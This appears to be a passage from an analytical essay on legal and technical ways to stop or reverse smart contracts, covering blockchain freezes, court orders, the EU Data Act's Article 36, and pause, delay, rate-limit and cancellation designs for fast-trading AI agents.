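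These interventions seem justified, because the money was stolen and would otherwise have disappeared. But they show that a Sui user relies on a majority of validators, and an Arbitrum user on nine council members, much as a marketplace's customer relies on its operator. Users can hold the council to a promise to intervene only in thefts if somebody has written that promise down. A dispute over payment for a logo would be much harder to decide than a theft, and a council that took such cases would soon need rules of evidence and appeals.

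### What a court can undo

A court can undo (rescind) a contract for fraud or mistake and return each side, as far as possible, to where it started. The judge must hear both sides, rely on grounds that the law already recognises and give reasons that a higher court can review, while token holders deciding on a fork don't have to do any of this.

But a court gives orders to people, and its order does not stop the program from running. The order works if the recipient can return the money or change the program. In February 2023, the English High Court ordered the company Oasis to help recover assets linked to an earlier theft. Oasis had kept a key to the software that managed the thief's deposits, and used it to retrieve ether worth about $225 million. The same order would have achieved nothing with Tornado Cash's contracts.

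The power to freeze assets can also attract new claimants. On May 1, 2026, a federal court in New York barred Arbitrum's token holders from moving the ether taken from Kelp DAO's attacker. Unchained reports that the request came from families who hold unpaid judgments against North Korea worth more than $877 million. They argue that the stolen ether is North Korean property, so they may collect it.

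The judge, Margaret Garnett, later let the token holders vote on sending the ether to Aave LLC, a company taking part in the recovery. According to yyctrader in *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH*, the restriction would still apply to the ether after it moved to Aave. A commentator quoted by ForkLog, PaperImperium, complained that the council had created a large pile of assets for lawyers to seize. The complaint is fair, but without the freeze the victims would probably have had nothing to claim.

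In a larger court case, Binance says a court in Abu Dhabi granted it a worldwide freezing order for $6.5 billion, according to DL News' *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto*. Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026) adds that a judge gave those holding the stolen assets six weeks to hand them over. The recovered money will stay separate while the parties dispute who owns it, and Binance may seek enforcement in Singapore. Councils and token issuers had frozen much of the money within days, while the courts are deciding who should finally get it. This division makes sense because a freeze has to be quick, but a mistake about ownership is hard to reverse once somebody has spent the money.

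### The EU's rule on stopping a contract

European law has tried to require a way to stop some smart contracts. Article 36 of the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers programs that carry out agreements to share data. It would cover B's data feed but not the logo. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, its main requirements include access controls, stored records and a safe way to end or interrupt the program. The program must also match the agreement it carries out. These duties fall on whoever sells the application or, in some cases, sets up the program for others.

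According to the act's preamble, stopping a contract implies the consent of both parties. The same joint control worked well for A and B because neither could use the stop button to renegotiate the price. It helps a victim of fraud less, because the other side won't agree to stop the contract.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed deleting Article 36 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. According to the European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2026), the Commission did so because it considers terms such as "robustness" unclear and thinks the duty to provide a stop mechanism may be incompatible with blockchains whose records nobody can change. Frankfurt School (2026) also supports the deletion and calls the article impracticable.

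The point about blockchains is only partly convincing. A program can include a stop function from the start, and using it adds a new entry to the ledger without changing an old one. The article is harder to apply to a program like Tornado Cash, whose makers have given up control of it. Brando Benifei, who wrote the draft opinion, proposes to clarify the article and keep minimum safeguards, which seems better than removing them.

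Article 36 is in force for now. The governments' compromise text of June 2026, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), kept the proposal to delete it, and the Council agreed its negotiating position on October 21. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reports that the Parliament will probably settle its own position in February 2027. The two must then agree before any change becomes law.

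### Delays, pauses and cancellation at the speed of agents

Designers often seek a compromise between a program nobody can change and a key that lets its holder change anything. They can delay changes, let someone pause the program but not take the money, or give the parties a short time to cancel. People developed all three with human reaction times in mind. Reid and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents fail.

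The public cases show how long human decisions take.

| Loss | Who intervened | Time before the intervention took effect |
|---|---|---|
| The DAO, 2016 | Most of the people running Ethereum | 33 days |
| Compound, 2021 | Token holders | At least 7 days |
| Cetus, 2025 | Sui's validators | Hours |
| Kelp DAO, 2026 | Arbitrum's council | About 2 days |
| Binance, 2026 | Arbitrum's council | About 1 day |

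The validators froze 73% of the money taken from Cetus, while the Arbitrum council froze 24% of that taken from Kelp DAO. The two groups acted at different speeds, and each could freeze only what was on its own network. Speed matters because thieves in the exploits that Blockaid reviewed typically moved stolen digital dollars within 18 minutes, faster than most councils can meet.

Ordinary mistakes also become more expensive when agents trade quickly. A faulty program that overpays by $5 on each of 20,000 orders a day loses $200,000 if it is stopped after two days and $700,000 if it is stopped after seven.

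A waiting period before a change takes effect lets users leave if they object. A principal's agent can read every proposed change, test its effects and withdraw within minutes, so an hour's notice might be enough where a person would need a week. But if thousands of agents tried to leave at once, the network could become as congested as it did during MakerDAO's auctions.

Leaving doesn't protect an investment a party has already made. If the program's owner announces that all prices will fall by a third, B can withdraw its deposit, but it can't recover the 60 it spent preparing the feed. A notice period therefore does little to prevent hold-up. A better rule would apply changes only to new contracts and let existing ones finish under the terms both sides accepted. Repairs to existing contracts would then need the parties' consent or an arbitrator's order.

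A power to pause is safer than a full upgrade key because the holder can't redirect the money. If the pause ends automatically after three days, abusing it usually does little damage. At 10% interest a year, holding B's 85 for three extra days costs B about 0.07. An indefinite pause is more dangerous, since a supplier that needs cash may accept a lower price to end it. Even a short pause can do harm when timing matters, for example if it stops a borrower from adding collateral while prices are falling.

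A person still has to notice the problem before pausing anything. On December 3, 2026, an attacker took about $2.23 million from Hydration, a lending and trading network. Hydration paused the network and then offered to let the attacker keep 10% in exchange for returning the rest, as White reports. The pause may have prevented further losses, but it didn't recover the stolen money.

Automatic limits can react faster than people can. Suppose a program holds $1.4 million for logo orders and normally pays out about $8,300 an hour. If it refuses to pay more than $20,000 in any hour, a thief who finds a mistake at midnight can take at most $160,000 before the staff arrive at eight. Without the limit, the thief could take everything in one transaction. Honest designers would have to wait for their money on an unusually busy day, which seems reasonable. The limit also needs protection, because anyone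 who can raise it with a single key can defeat it.

A cancellation window gives a principal time to catch and undo an agent's mistake. Suppose A's agent orders the data feed at three in the morning, and the contract lets A cancel without charge until nine. This creates no hold-up as long as B waits until nine before spending the 60. If B has to start at once, A could threaten to cancel just before nine unless B lowers the price.

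European consumer law similarly generally gives people 14 days to withdraw from an online purchase, but excludes goods made to the customer's specifications, which the seller may be unable to sell to anyone else. A withdrawal period also doesn't help when the buyer uses the product immediately, as with an AI model's answer that costs a tenth of a cent. In such cases, a limit on the agent's total spending protects the principal better.

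Free cancellation is also easier to abuse when agents do the ordering. A's agent could reserve feeds from ten suppliers overnight, compare them, and cancel nine at 8.59. Each supplier would have held capacity for an order that was unlikely to go ahead. A person might find this too much trouble, but an agent could do it every night. Suppliers could charge a small fee for each cancellation, perhaps 1 on an order of 85. A principal correcting a mistake would lose 1, while a buyer that cancelled nine orders a night would pay 9 a night.
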